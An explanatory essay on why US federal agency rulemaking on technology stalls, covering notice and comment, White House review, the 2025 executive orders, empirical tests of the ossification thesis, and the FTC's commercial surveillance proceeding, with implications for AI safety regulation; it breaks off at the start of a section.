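# Why US agency rulemaking on technology stalls, and what that predicts for AI safety rules

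## How a federal rule is made, and where it can stop

Rulemaking is the process by which a US federal agency writes rules using power that a statute gives it. Congress legislates in broad terms, and agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, work out the detail. A valid rule has the force of law. According to *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, a 2013 overview by the Congressional Research Service, agencies usually issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, on subjects from the timing of bridge openings to the arsenic in drinking water.

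Rules for fast-moving technology have a poorer record than that total suggests. Agencies have announced such rules and then let them lapse, dropped them partway, or lost them in court. Many AI safety proposals rely on an agency to write the binding requirements, so it matters what stopped the earlier rules and whether the same causes would stop AI safety rules.

Expectations about how fast agencies make rules differ widely. In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, the legal scholars Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) list speed among agencies' advantages over Congress. But *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, cites an older estimate by the advocacy group Public Citizen that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA.

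### The statute behind every rule

An agency has only the lawmaking power that Congress delegates to it by statute, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds that power. These grants vary widely in precision. The pension insurance statute set premiums to the dollar, which left the agency in charge nothing to decide, while the Agricultural Adjustment Act asked the Secretary of Agriculture for little more than "orderly" marketing of crops, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A vague grant is easier to attack, even though it seems to give an agency more power, because courts now demand clear authorization for rules of vast significance. Grants are also limited by subject matter. Sharma and Rozenshtein give the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which might govern AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance.

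Congress can either permit an agency to issue a rule or require it to. Courts may compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed or unlawfully withheld, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A person suing over an agency's inaction has a much better case if the statute required the agency to act.

### From first draft to proposal

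In an invented example, Congress has told a Household Devices Commission to set "reasonable safety standards" for internet-connected home products. Software crashes in electronic door locks have trapped several families indoors, and the commission's engineers want every such lock to open by hand from the inside.

Agency staff start by collecting accident reports, testing locks and drafting text. At this stage the agency's chair can end the project by moving two people to other work. Doing so has almost no consequences for the chair, and the only public trace may be a target date that keeps slipping in the Unified Agenda, the government-wide list of rules under development. Congress can also stop the work with a sentence in a spending bill. In the 1990s, an appropriations act barred the Department of Transportation from spending money on any change to fuel economy standards, and the standard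 for light trucks stayed at 20.7 miles per gallon.

The commission may then publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM) to ask questions before any rule text exists, such as how often the locks fail and what a manual release would cost. This step is optional for most agencies, though the FTC's own slower procedure requires it. Public Citizen found that rules with an advance notice took more than four years on average. Legal Planet does not blame the notice for the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for rules that were going to be hard anyway. The commission can still stop easily at this stage because it has committed only to asking questions.

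The next step is an economic analysis. If the lock rule could affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, the staff must estimate its costs and benefits and those of feasible alternatives, with numbers where possible. Since 2025, Executive Order 14192 has also required agencies, as far as the law permits, to offset the cost of each new rule by eliminating costs from at least ten old ones. OMB's *Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* guidance (2025) applies this to independent agencies, but a young commission has few old rules from which to cut costs.

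### White House review

The draft now goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the White House. President Reagan set up this central review in 1981, and President Clinton's 1993 order still supplies its framework. ASPE's *Executive Order #12866*, the health department's copy of the text, lists four tests for a "significant" rule, and a rule that meets any one of them is subject to review. The best known is the $100 million threshold. Another is whether the rule raises "novel legal or policy issues", which a rule on a new technology will nearly always do.

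OIRA has ten working days to review an advance notice and 90 calendar days to review a proposed or final rule. The budget director can extend the review once by 30 days, and the agency head can ask for more time, with no stated limit. If OIRA returns a draft, it must explain why in writing. If the agency head disagrees and cannot settle the dispute with OIRA, the President or Vice President decides.

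Until 2025 this review applied only to agencies under the President's direct control, not to independent agencies, whose members the President could dismiss only for cause. Executive Order 14215 of February 18, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) extended it to the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the other independent agencies, exempting little more than the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025), set April 21, 2025 as the date for full compliance and included advance notices and general guidance documents. Under the 1993 order an agency may publish if the review period ends without OIRA returning the draft, but Clark told the newly covered agencies to publish only after OIRA has concluded its review.

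The 2025 order also lets OMB bar an independent agency from spending on particular activities, to the extent the law allows, and makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on the agency's staff. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the President may remove FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to cover the members of dozens of similar bodies (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A commissioner who tries to publish the lock rule against the President's wishes now probably risks being fired.

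The White House faces few consequences for stopping a rule at this point. OIRA may return a draft that conflicts with the President's priorities, but Clark describes public return letters as a last resort. If the commission withdraws its draft after a difficult phone call, the public log will record that the agency asked to withdraw it. A lock-safety group cannot sue to enforce the 90 days, because the order creates no rights that outsiders can enforce.

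Formal review appears to take a modest share of rulemaking time. Legal Planet sampled five years between 2002 and 2012 and estimated the share at 3 to 9 percent for economically significant rules. That estimate excludes the informal review of some drafts before submission, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes, and the months an agency may spend preparing for objections. It also doesn't show how many drafts never became rules.

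### From comments to the courtroom

After review, the commission publishes its proposed rule (NPRM) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Section 553 of the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, requires the agency to cite its legal authority in the notice, let anyone interested comment in writing, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Agencies usually allow at least 30 days for comments, and the 1993 order recommends 60.

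Lock makers write in to argue that a manual release will help burglars. They can't veto the rule, but the commission must respond to comments, and opponents can use any objection it fails to answer in a lawsuit. There can be many comments to get through. The FTC received over 26,000 on its proposal to ban non-compete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival. Dropping the rule at this stage would waste years of staff work and disappoint people who have seen the text, but it would also leave opponents with nothing to sue over.

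The commissioners then vote on a final text, OIRA reviews it again, and the rule appears in the Federal Register, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. A change of president in those weeks can stop or delay the rule. The memorandum of January 20, 2025, as summarized by PolicyRisk, told agencies to withdraw any rule they had sent to the Federal Register that was not yet published, and to consider postponing by 60 days any published rule that had not yet taken effect. According to OMB's *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (2025), a signed letter was enough to request withdrawal of a rule, even one already on public display before printing.

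The FTC published its final rule on hidden fees on January 10, 2025, only ten days before the inauguration. It had issued an advance notice in November 2022 and a proposal a year later, and held a hearing in April 2024. Thirty months passed between the first notice and the day the rule took effect, according to the dates in the Federal Trade Commission's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025). The final rule covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging.

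After an agency issues a final rule, Congress can overturn it under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 by a simple majority in both houses. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution if the Senate acts within a set period, and a rule issued in the last months of a session faces a new period in the next one. The President must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it, so this outcome is the hardest to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* counts 43 rules overturned by October 2026, 23 of them in the 2025–2026 Congress. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reports that for two decades lawmakers had used the act successfully only once. Brugger, writing nine months before the November 2026 elections,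 added that a Democratic win in either chamber might force President Trump to start vetoing such resolutions.

Anyone the rule harms can meanwhile sue. A court may vacate a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. A manufacturer facing a costly redesign of every lock it sells will often find it cheaper to risk a lawsuit, and the commission could lose all its work if the court vacates the rule.

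### Four endings

An agency *stalls* a rule by taking no action on it, usually with no announcement. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance, three years after issuing its advance notice. An agency *withdraws* a rule by dropping it before it is final, and *rescinds* a rule by repealing it after it is final. A court *vacates* a rule by striking it down, as one did to the FTC's rule on car dealers' sales practices. Repeal by Congress is a separate category.

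A single failure rate would mix up causes that call for different remedies. When a rule stalls or is withdrawn, the places to look are the agency's leadership, its budget and the White House. When a court vacates a rule, the problem lies in the statute or the agency's reasoning, and more staff may not help. Rescissions tend to follow elections. A tally built from published decisions will also overstate the importance of courts, because a court ruling has a date and a docket number while a stalled rule often has neither. The same rule can be counted twice if an agency formally repeals text that a court has already struck down.

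A court that vacates a rule can remove it for everyone, including companies that never sued. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* notes that this power has looked less secure since the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in 2025.

Repealing a rule has become quicker. An agency must ordinarily go through notice and comment to repeal a rule, as it must to make one. In October 2025, OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* cut the presumptive limit on White House review to 28 days for repeals that rest on a factual record, and to 14 days for repeals of rules that the agency considers unlawful on their face. Clark justified the change by citing "ossification", the thesis that added procedure and court review have made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies do less of it. According to The Regulatory Review's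 *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025), the faster review applies to actions that reduce or remove regulation.

### Exceptions to notice and comment

An agency can skip the proposal and the comments when it finds "good cause", meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding and its reasons with the rule. If a faulty update were trapping hundreds of people a day, the lock commission could plausibly act at once. Courts have also accepted good cause where Congress set a deadline too short for comments. OMB goes much further, arguing that comments are "unnecessary" whenever an agency concludes that an existing rule is plainly unlawful, and that the agency can therefore repeal the rule without them.

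Agencies in a hurry often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, included this approach in its recommendations on good cause, with the agency amending the rule after receiving comments (ACUS 1983). JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, a law-firm note, warns that overusing such rules could lead to litigation after they are issued.

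Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt from notice and comment. The exemption from White House review is narrower and does not include procurement rules or rules on importing or exporting non-defense goods. An agency regulating overseas sales of a civilian technology might therefore avoid public comment but still need OIRA's approval. Congress can write further exemptions into particular statutes, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), a later law displaces the standard procedure only if it does so expressly.

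### Guidance, consent orders and statutes

The lock commission has other tools, and so does Congress.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Everyone it covers | Usually years; at once under an exception | A new rulemaking, a court, or Congress |
| Guidance | Nobody outside the agency, formally | No comment period, but White House review may apply | The agency withdraws it; Congress can overturn some of it |
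| Consent order | The company that settles | As long as investigation and bargaining take | The agency changes or ends it, or it expires |
| Statute | Everyone it covers, the agency included | Depends on votes in both houses and usually a signature | Another statute, or a constitutional ruling |

Guidance would let the commission tell lock makers what it considers safe. A maker could ignore it but might be reluctant to, because guidance suggests whom the agency will investigate next. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe a similar effect with the voluntary standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which companies often follow even though the institute has no enforcement powers.

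A consent order ends an enforcement case against one company. Suppose the commission finds that a manufacturer hid failures in its locks, and the manufacturer agrees to recall them and submit to audits. Those promises bind only that manufacturer, though its competitors may take the order as a warning. The commission can issue an order without notifying the whole industry, and the Congressional Review Act does not apply to it.

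Congress could also write the requirement itself, by passing a law that every connected lock must open by hand from the inside. Such a self-executing duty binds without any agency rule, so there is no proposal to stall and no final rule for a later commission to rescind. But Congress would have to settle the wording in advance and pass another law if the locks changed.

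## Theories of delay and the statistical studies that test them

Scholars have offered three main explanations for why rules stall. Outsiders may have imposed so much procedure on agencies that every rule is too burdensome to write. Agencies may time their rules to suit the politics of the moment. Or they may have too few people to write all their rules, so some are left waiting. In 2016, a writer at Legal Planet knew of no hard evidence on the relative weight of the causes of delay, partly because most of them operate out of public view. The answer matters to anyone drafting an AI safety statute, because exempting an agency from a few procedural steps would do little for a rule that the agency is holding back until Congress is friendlier.

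### Ossification

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, applied the word "ossification" to rulemaking at a Duke Law School conference in 1990. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity developed the idea in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He described notice and comment as "so heavily laden with additional procedures, analytical requirements, and external review mechanisms" that its advantage over deciding case by case was no longer obvious. He added that agencies had begun looking for less participatory ways to regulate.

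Supporters of the ossification thesis blame the courts most. In the early 1970s the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, began aggressively using its power to strike down arbitrary rules. Under its "hard look" review, an agency had to explain its decision in detail, justify any departure from past decisions and consider alternatives. Most lawyers read a 1983 Supreme Court decision as approving some version of this. According to the literature survey in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), McGarity thought that assembling the evidence and drafting the explanation might well be the most time-consuming part of making a rule. The cost-benefit analysis that the White House requires could, by McGarity's account, cost more than $2 million. Congress has added separate analyses of the effects on small businesses, paperwork and the environment.

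Richard Pierce, an administrative law professor at George Washington University, argued that an agency will seldom start a rule if it expects the work to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, with a 50 percent chance of surviving in court. In a hypothetical case where each rule takes 20,000 hours and has an even chance in court, the agency needs an average of 40,000 hours for each rule that survives. If another 10,000 hours spent strengthening the record raised the chance of survival to 75 percent, every rule would take longer, and the average would still be 40,000 hours for each surviving rule.

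If agencies reason this way, they should propose fewer rules, take longer to finish them, abandon more of them partway, and turn to guidance and other informal documents instead. Yackee and Yackee looked for these four effects.

The thesis grew out of case studies. In one of the best known, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied the federal auto safety agency. The agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over its recalls, and it came to rely almost entirely on recalls. This history makes the mechanism believable, but it doesn't show how many other agencies made the same shift.

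### Strategic delay

Some rules move quickly through the same procedures, which is hard to explain if the procedures cause the delay. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Rachel Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that agencies control the pace on purpose. A rule takes a lot of work, and the President, Congress or a court can undo it or punish the agency for it. According to Potter, an agency hurries to lock in a rule when the political climate is favorable ("fast-tracking") and otherwise goes slowly in the hope that the climate will improve ("slow-rolling").

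The lock commission might rush out its final rule before an election if it expects to lose allies in Congress. If Congress is already hostile, the commission might order another study. Neither choice depends on how hard it is to write a standard for locks.

Agencies can also use deadlines to limit White House review. Elliott has described an agency sending its draft for review just before a court-ordered deadline, so that reviewers have no time to get the changes they want.

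### Priorities and capacity

The Food and Drug Administration began work in 1959 on a rule setting how much of peanut butter must be peanuts, and an appeals court upheld it in 1970. The agency proposed 95 percent, then 90, when the two leading brands contained 87. The hearing transcript ran to nearly 8,000 pages. The case partly fits the ossification theory, because the agency was using a trial-like procedure much heavier than notice and comment. But Robert Hamilton, the legal scholar who reconstructed the case, attributed a good part of the delay to officials who thought the rule relatively unimportant and failed to prioritize it.

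Agencies also delay their own rules. In 2010 Yackee and Yackee interviewed eleven regulators at the Department of the Interior. Several named the department's own lawyers as one of the most important sources of delay, and some rule writers apparently thought of the lawyers' office as a "black hole" where a draft could sit for months or years. The lawyers put lawsuits first. One agency in the department had hired someone solely to file paperwork-burden requests, which the White House almost never refused.

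How an agency staffs a rule also seems to affect how long it takes. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied the economically significant rules that agencies proposed over four years and found that rules took less time when more types of staff were closely involved. Broad teams may speed up a rule, or managers may assign broad teams to rules they already want finished, but either way the speed depends on choices inside the agency.

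| Explanation | Which rules should be slow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ossification | Rules that face the most analysis and review | Rules with extra review finish as fast as the rest |
| Strategic delay | Rules that the President, Congress or the courts dislike | The pace stays the same whoever holds power |
| Priorities and capacity | Rules that leaders rank low or staff thinly | Output stays the same when budgets and duties change |

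The explanations can all be true at once. A new procedural requirement burdens an understaffed agency more than a well-staffed one, and a hostile court gives an agency reason both to wait and to write a longer record.

### Forty years at the Interior Department

A fair test of ossification needs data from before the burdens arrived, but the government's computer database of rules only goes back to 1983, well after that. Yackee and Yackee therefore built their own database. They searched digitized copies of the Federal Register for every proposal that the Department of the Interior put out for comment from 1950 through 1990, checked each hit by hand, and matched the proposals to final rules. They chose Interior because its main bureaus existed throughout the period, whereas the EPA and the workplace safety agency date only from 1970, and because its rules range from endangered species and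 mining to free speech in national parks. The database contained 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, which they used to compare the years up to 1975 with the years after.

| Interior Department rules | Through 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
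| Final within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |

Two of the four predictions fail here. The department proposed more rules in the supposedly ossified years and abandoned them at the same rate as before. Yackee and Yackee also counted informal alternatives to rules, including regulations issued without comment, news releases, published legal opinions and orders from the Secretary. None of these rose in a way that suggests the department was using them instead of rules, though they call this test preliminary because no single source tracks such documents.

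The evidence supports the prediction about speed much better. The share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half. Yackee and Yackee accept that rules took longer but doubt that they took too long, since about 90 percent were still final within roughly two years and only 17 took five years or more. They also point out that the public got fuller explanations in return. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. A typical 1959 rule answered all public comments in a single sentence, while a 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park answered them in nearly 6,000 words. McGarity could reasonably reply that writing these longer explanations is the burden he was describing.

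Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that their study makes the department look faster than it was, because its timing figures leave out withdrawn rules and count only the time after a proposal is published.

Most of the growth in volume came from one bureau. After Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service went from about 18 proposals a year to about 50, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the department's increase. The other bureaus together rose from about 54 to 61, but that includes a surface-mining office, new in 1977, that averaged about 11. The older bureaus were proposing about as many rules as before, or slightly fewer.

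Spending fell at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Park Service, and their rule proposals fell by 28 and 20 percent. Spending rose at the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management, and both proposed more rules. This pattern fits the idea that agencies write the rules that Congress presses them to write and that they can afford. Evidence from four bureaus is only suggestive, but added procedure can't easily explain why two of them proposed more.

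### Federal rules since the 1980s

Other researchers have studied more agencies over shorter periods. *In Search of Slowness*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, surveys their results, most of which count against the ossification thesis. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found almost no meaningful association between White House review and the time a rule took. Anne Joseph O'Connell studied twenty years of federal rules and looked closely at ten agencies, nine of which took less than two years on average to finish a rule. Stuart Shapiro compared matched states whose agencies faced different procedural hurdles and found that party politics, rather than procedure, affected the pace of their rules.

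Yackee and Yackee ran the largest test in 2010, using 14,495 rules that federal agencies had begun between 1988 and 2006. They estimated what affected the time from proposal to final rule, controlling for factors such as departmental budgets and deadlines. Most rules took well under two years. White House review and the three other procedural requirements they tested were associated with faster completion. They suggest that agencies pay more attention to rules that have to go through review. But for a small group of rules that had already taken far longer than usual for other reasons, review added to the delay.

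Part of the hastening effect may come from which rules get reviewed. A President who wants a rule will have it reviewed and also press for it to be finished. A draft that the White House blocks before publication never becomes a proposal, so it can't lengthen the average time from proposal to final rule. Still, the 2010 result does show that review of published proposals did not routinely add long delays, at least in those years. Yackee and Yackee put the average review of a proposal at 44 days under President Reagan and 48 under the first President Bush.

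The best evidence on the claim about courts is William Jordan's 2000 study, which traced the rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. Agencies often rescued their policy fairly quickly by explaining it better. Yackee and Yackee report that agencies failed to do so in five of 61 cases, while The Regulatory Review gives the number of cases as 71. Either way, agencies lost the policy for good less than a tenth of the time.

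Jordan's result weakens the idea that a loss in court throws away years of work. It can't measure how many years agencies spent protecting their rules against such a loss, or how many rules they never wrote for fear of one. How much agencies should fear a loss depends heavily on its odds. Pierce had put the share of challenged decisions that the D.C. Circuit sent back at 60 percent, but Patricia Wald, a judge on the court, put it at 22 percent. If each rule takes 20,000 hours, as in the hypothetical example, an agency spends about 26,000 hours per surviving rule at Wald's rate and 50,000 at Pierce's. All these figures describe the courts of the 1980s and 1990s, and judges now review new rules differently.

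Potter's study is the main test of strategic delay. It uses event-history analysis, which estimates how a rule's chance of completion changes over time as circumstances change. Across more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, Potter found that rulemaking slowed significantly when the President, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency. The complexity of the rules did not account for the slowdown.

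An agency that chooses to wait looks much the same in such data as one that somebody is blocking. When a rule slows down under an unsympathetic President, the staff may be delaying it deliberately, or the White House may be holding up the draft. The finding about courts is easier to interpret, because judges normally see a rule only after it is final and can't hold up a draft. An agency that slows down when the courts look hostile must be anticipating their review. It could be strengthening its record, as McGarity would expect, but Potter tested for such extra diligence and found that it didn't fit the pattern.

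### Pierce's reply

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, answered Yackee and Yackee in the same issue of the same law review. He admired their Interior Department data and conceded that supporters of the ossification thesis, himself included, had often stated it too broadly. They had never meant it to cover all rules, he argued, and agencies can issue uncontroversial ones quickly and cheaply. In his view, the problem lies in high-stakes, controversial rules, which correspond roughly to the hundred or so each year that the White House classes as economically significant.

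If he is right about that, averages over all rules can't prove him wrong. If 100 of 3,000 rules take eight years each and the other 2,900 take one, the average is only about fifteen months, so a department could be very slow on every important rule and still have a low average.

But the narrower thesis has less evidence than Pierce's confidence suggests. He says every study of economically significant rules has found strong evidence of ossification, but he grants that most of these studies cover one rule or a few, and that none is large enough to be statistically reliable. Yackee and Yackee found in their 2010 data that rules the agencies labeled economically significant were no more likely to be delayed than other rules. Interior's slowest rules also weren't obviously its most important. The 17 that took five years or more included rules on vocational training for Native American adults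 and on leases of federal land.

Pierce's objection about when to start measuring is stronger. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and measured the time before the proposal as well as after it. The EPA took an average of four years to publish a proposal and another year and a half to issue the final rule. A researcher who started measuring at the proposal would have missed nearly three-quarters of that time. In many cases the EPA then kept changing the rule for years in response to petitions and lawsuits. Pierce blames the courts for the long period before the proposal, because they reject final rules that the proposal didn't foreshadow, so an agency has to work out nearly everything before it publishes anything.

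Pierce then applies the EPA's ratio to Interior and concludes that most of Interior's rules took six to eight years. This goes too far, because the ratio comes from emission standards for toxic chemicals, and nothing suggests that the Park Service needed four years to draft a rule on signs. Even if the ratio did apply, most Interior rules would have taken under four years in total, because they became final within a year of being proposed.

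Pierce also disputes the dates. Ossification, he argues, set in before 1975, and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 partly *relieved* it by stopping lower courts from demanding oral hearings before a rule. Comparing the years on either side of 1975 would then be pointless. It's hard to square this with the Interior figures, though. If the burden was easing, rules should have sped up, and instead the share finished within 200 days dropped from 80 to 40 percent. (Pierce does say that hard look review survived and kept adding work, which may be the answer.)

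He would prefer a comparison with the years before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed what agencies did. His example is the board Congress set up in 1852 to make safety rules for steamboat boilers. The board faced no court review and almost no required procedure, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. The modern auto safety agency, by contrast, needed almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. The contrast is striking, but the two cases are more than a century apart and differ in much besides court review.

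Pierce proposes two ways to judge whether rulemaking takes too long. One is to compare it with the deadlines that Congress writes into statutes, which agencies often miss. The other is to rely on the opinion of people who know the agencies, nearly all of whom believe that rulemaking has ossified. The second is a poor test here, because the dispute began with the suspicion that these experts had generalized from memorable cases.

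### Rules that nobody began

McGarity told Yackee and Yackee in conversation that he had claimed only that rulemaking was worse than it should be, not that it had become worse, and that his claim might not be testable. Testing it is difficult because every study described so far counts rules that an agency began. An agency that considers a hazard, expects six years of work and a lawsuit, and does nothing leaves no document to count.

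Statisticians call this survivorship bias. A sample that contains only the cases that passed a filter gives a misleading picture of the filter. It can hide a problem or even make a worsening one appear to improve.

Suppose the Household Devices Commission's engineers list 40 hazards that need a rule in one decade and 40 more in the next. Some need only a simple rule, such as a warning label, while others need a hard one, such as a standard for the software in locks. Between the two decades, courts and the White House make every rule take more work. The commission responds by attempting almost none of the hard ones, and it finishes every rule it begins.

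| Household Devices Commission (invented) | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 16, at 10 months each | 11, at 12 months each |
| Hard rules | 8, at 40 months each | 1, at 60 months |
| Average time per rule | 20 months | 16 months |
| Hazards left without a rule | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Simple rules took longer and hard rules took much longer, yet the average time fell by four months. The completion rate was 100 percent in both decades. A researcher who had only the published rules would conclude that the agency was speeding up, even though 70 percent of the hazards on its list had no rule.

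The researcher might notice that the number of rules had halved, from 24 to 12, but could miss this if Congress also gave the commission a new routine duty, such as approving test laboratories, that produced another 12 simple rules at 12 months each. The total would return to 24 and the average would drop again, to 14 months, but the hazards would be no better covered. Interior may have been in a similar position when endangered species rules made up most of its growth, though no one can tell from the published record whether its bureaus were also dropping harder rules. Yackee and Yackee accept that agencies might forgo controversial proposals and that their data can't detect it.

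They tried to address the gap indirectly by asking whether the need for rules had risen. They used how often members of Congress mentioned each bureau and a polling index of how much government the public wanted. The index was lower in 1990 than in the 1960s, so the public, at least, wasn't demanding more rules. But a poll about government in general is a poor guide to demand for technical rules such as boiler standards, and neither measure counts hazards.

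It's more informative to start from the statutes. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, collected the grants of rulemaking power that Congress had made to a number of agencies over more than forty years and looked for rules issued in response. Agencies had issued binding rules for only about 40 percent of the grants. They were more likely to act when Congress ordered a rule than when it merely allowed one, but the difference was smaller than one might expect, and in a fairly large minority of cases they issued no rule even under a clear command. (Deadlines also raised the odds.)

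So most grants of rulemaking power led to no rule, while nearly nine in ten of Interior's published proposals became final. The two figures are compatible because the losses come before an agency publishes a proposal. Many of the statutes in the 60 percent only permitted a rule, and an agency may sensibly decide that one isn't needed, so the figure is not a failure rate. The count also leaves out every hazard for which Congress granted no power, which for a new technology could be most of them.

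An agency may decline to start a rule because writing it takes too much work, because the politics are wrong, or because its staff are busy, so all three explanations could account for the missing rules. A command from Congress helps, which suggests priorities play some part, since an order to write a rule doesn't make it any easier to write.

### From routine rules to contested technology

The large samples consist mostly of ordinary rules, and they show that notice and comment doesn't by itself stop such rules. Thousands pass through it every year, usually in under two years from proposal. Anyone who says that a technology rule failed because the procedure is impossibly slow needs to explain why it didn't stop the ordinary rules.

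Contested rules may behave differently, and some of the evidence for this is in the same data. Between 1974 and 1990, nearly all Fish and Wildlife Service proposals unrelated to endangered species became final within a year. Of the endangered species proposals, slightly under 60 percent were final after one year and about 85 percent after two. Endangered species rules rest on complicated science, and some are highly controversial. The proposal to list the polar bear, for instance, drew more than 600,000 comments. These rules are probably the closest match in the Interior data to a rule on a new technology. Most still became final, many with the help of a statutory deadline.

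The 2010 study also found that White House review slowed the few rules that had already stalled for other reasons. A disputed AI safety rule seems more likely than most to be one of them.

The EPA's air pollutant rules may be a better guide to duration than anything from Interior, since they too required the agency to master an industry's technology and then defend its numbers in court. If a rulemaking of that length, about five and a half years, began in December 2026, the agency would publish its final rule in mid-2032. That might be tolerable for a smokestack, but if the technology changes within months, the evidence in the record could be out of date before the comment period opened. The quick repair that Jordan observed, in which the agency explains the same rule better, might then no longer work.

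Politics has also changed since these samples ended, in 1990 for the Interior data and in 2006 for the 14,495 federal rules. Independent commissions could then delay rules with some safety until a hostile President left office. They now have much less room to do so, because the President can review their drafts and fire their members. Congress has begun to overturn finished rules far more often, which should give agencies more reason to finish rules while their allies are in power. Potter's explanation therefore probably matters more now than it did for the rules in her data, although nobody has yet tested it on the period since 2025.

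Statistics that measure the time from proposal to final rule also miss rules that stop before a proposal, as technology rules tend to do. The FTC's rule on commercial surveillance never got past its advance notice, so it would be missing from these figures rather than counted as slow or abandoned.

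## The FTC's commercial surveillance proceeding, 2022 to 2026

Those figures would leave out the FTC's surveillance rule, which was never issued but left a long public record. In August 2022 the FTC published an advance notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), asking whether it should regulate how companies collect, use and sell personal data, including the automated decisions they base on it. The agency had proposed no rule by January 2025, when its leadership changed, and it has since taken up only a small part of the subject. This is partly because of a procedure that Congress wrote for the FTC alone.

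### The Section 18 procedure

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in general terms, and the FTC usually applies the ban to one company at a time. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 18 lets the FTC write a rule that names specific practices as unfair or deceptive. Such a rule mainly adds deterrence, because a company that breaks it can face civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone generally doesn't allow.

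The procedure has more steps than ordinary notice and comment, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022). To stop exercise apps from sending users' health data to advertisers, for example, the FTC would have to publish an advance notice describing the area of inquiry, its objective and the alternatives it was considering, and send a copy to its oversight committees in Congress.

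The FTC would then need reason to believe that the practice is *prevalent*. It can rely on its past cease-and-desist orders against the practice, or on other information that indicates a widespread pattern. For the exercise-app rule, it could already cite its 2021 settlement with Flo Health, a fertility-tracking app that had shared users' health data with Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. Staff would still want evidence about other apps, since one order does little to show a pattern across the market.

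Using that evidence, the FTC would draft the exact text of the rule and show it to the committees 30 days before publishing it. If the rule would have large economic effects, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and reasonable alternatives. Unlike the analysis that the White House requires, this one is required by statute, and a court can strike down a rule if the FTC never prepared it.

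Anyone interested may then ask to speak at an informal hearing. If people disagree about a fact the rule depends on, they may cross-examine each other's witnesses as far as necessary. An app maker might bring an economist to argue that advertising pays for its free version, and a consumer group could question the economist in front of the presiding officer. The officer recommends a decision to the commissioners. If they adopt the rule, they must explain how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and how the rule will affect the economy.

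The app maker has 60 days to sue in a federal appeals court. The court must strike down the rule if "substantial evidence" in the rulemaking record doesn't support it. Lawyers usually regard this test as somewhat stricter than the ordinary one against arbitrary rules. The court must also strike down the rule if the FTC's limits on cross-examination kept out facts needed for a fair decision. Limiting cross-examination can therefore save the FTC a few weeks but also give its opponents grounds to challenge the rule.

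### Why Congress made it slow

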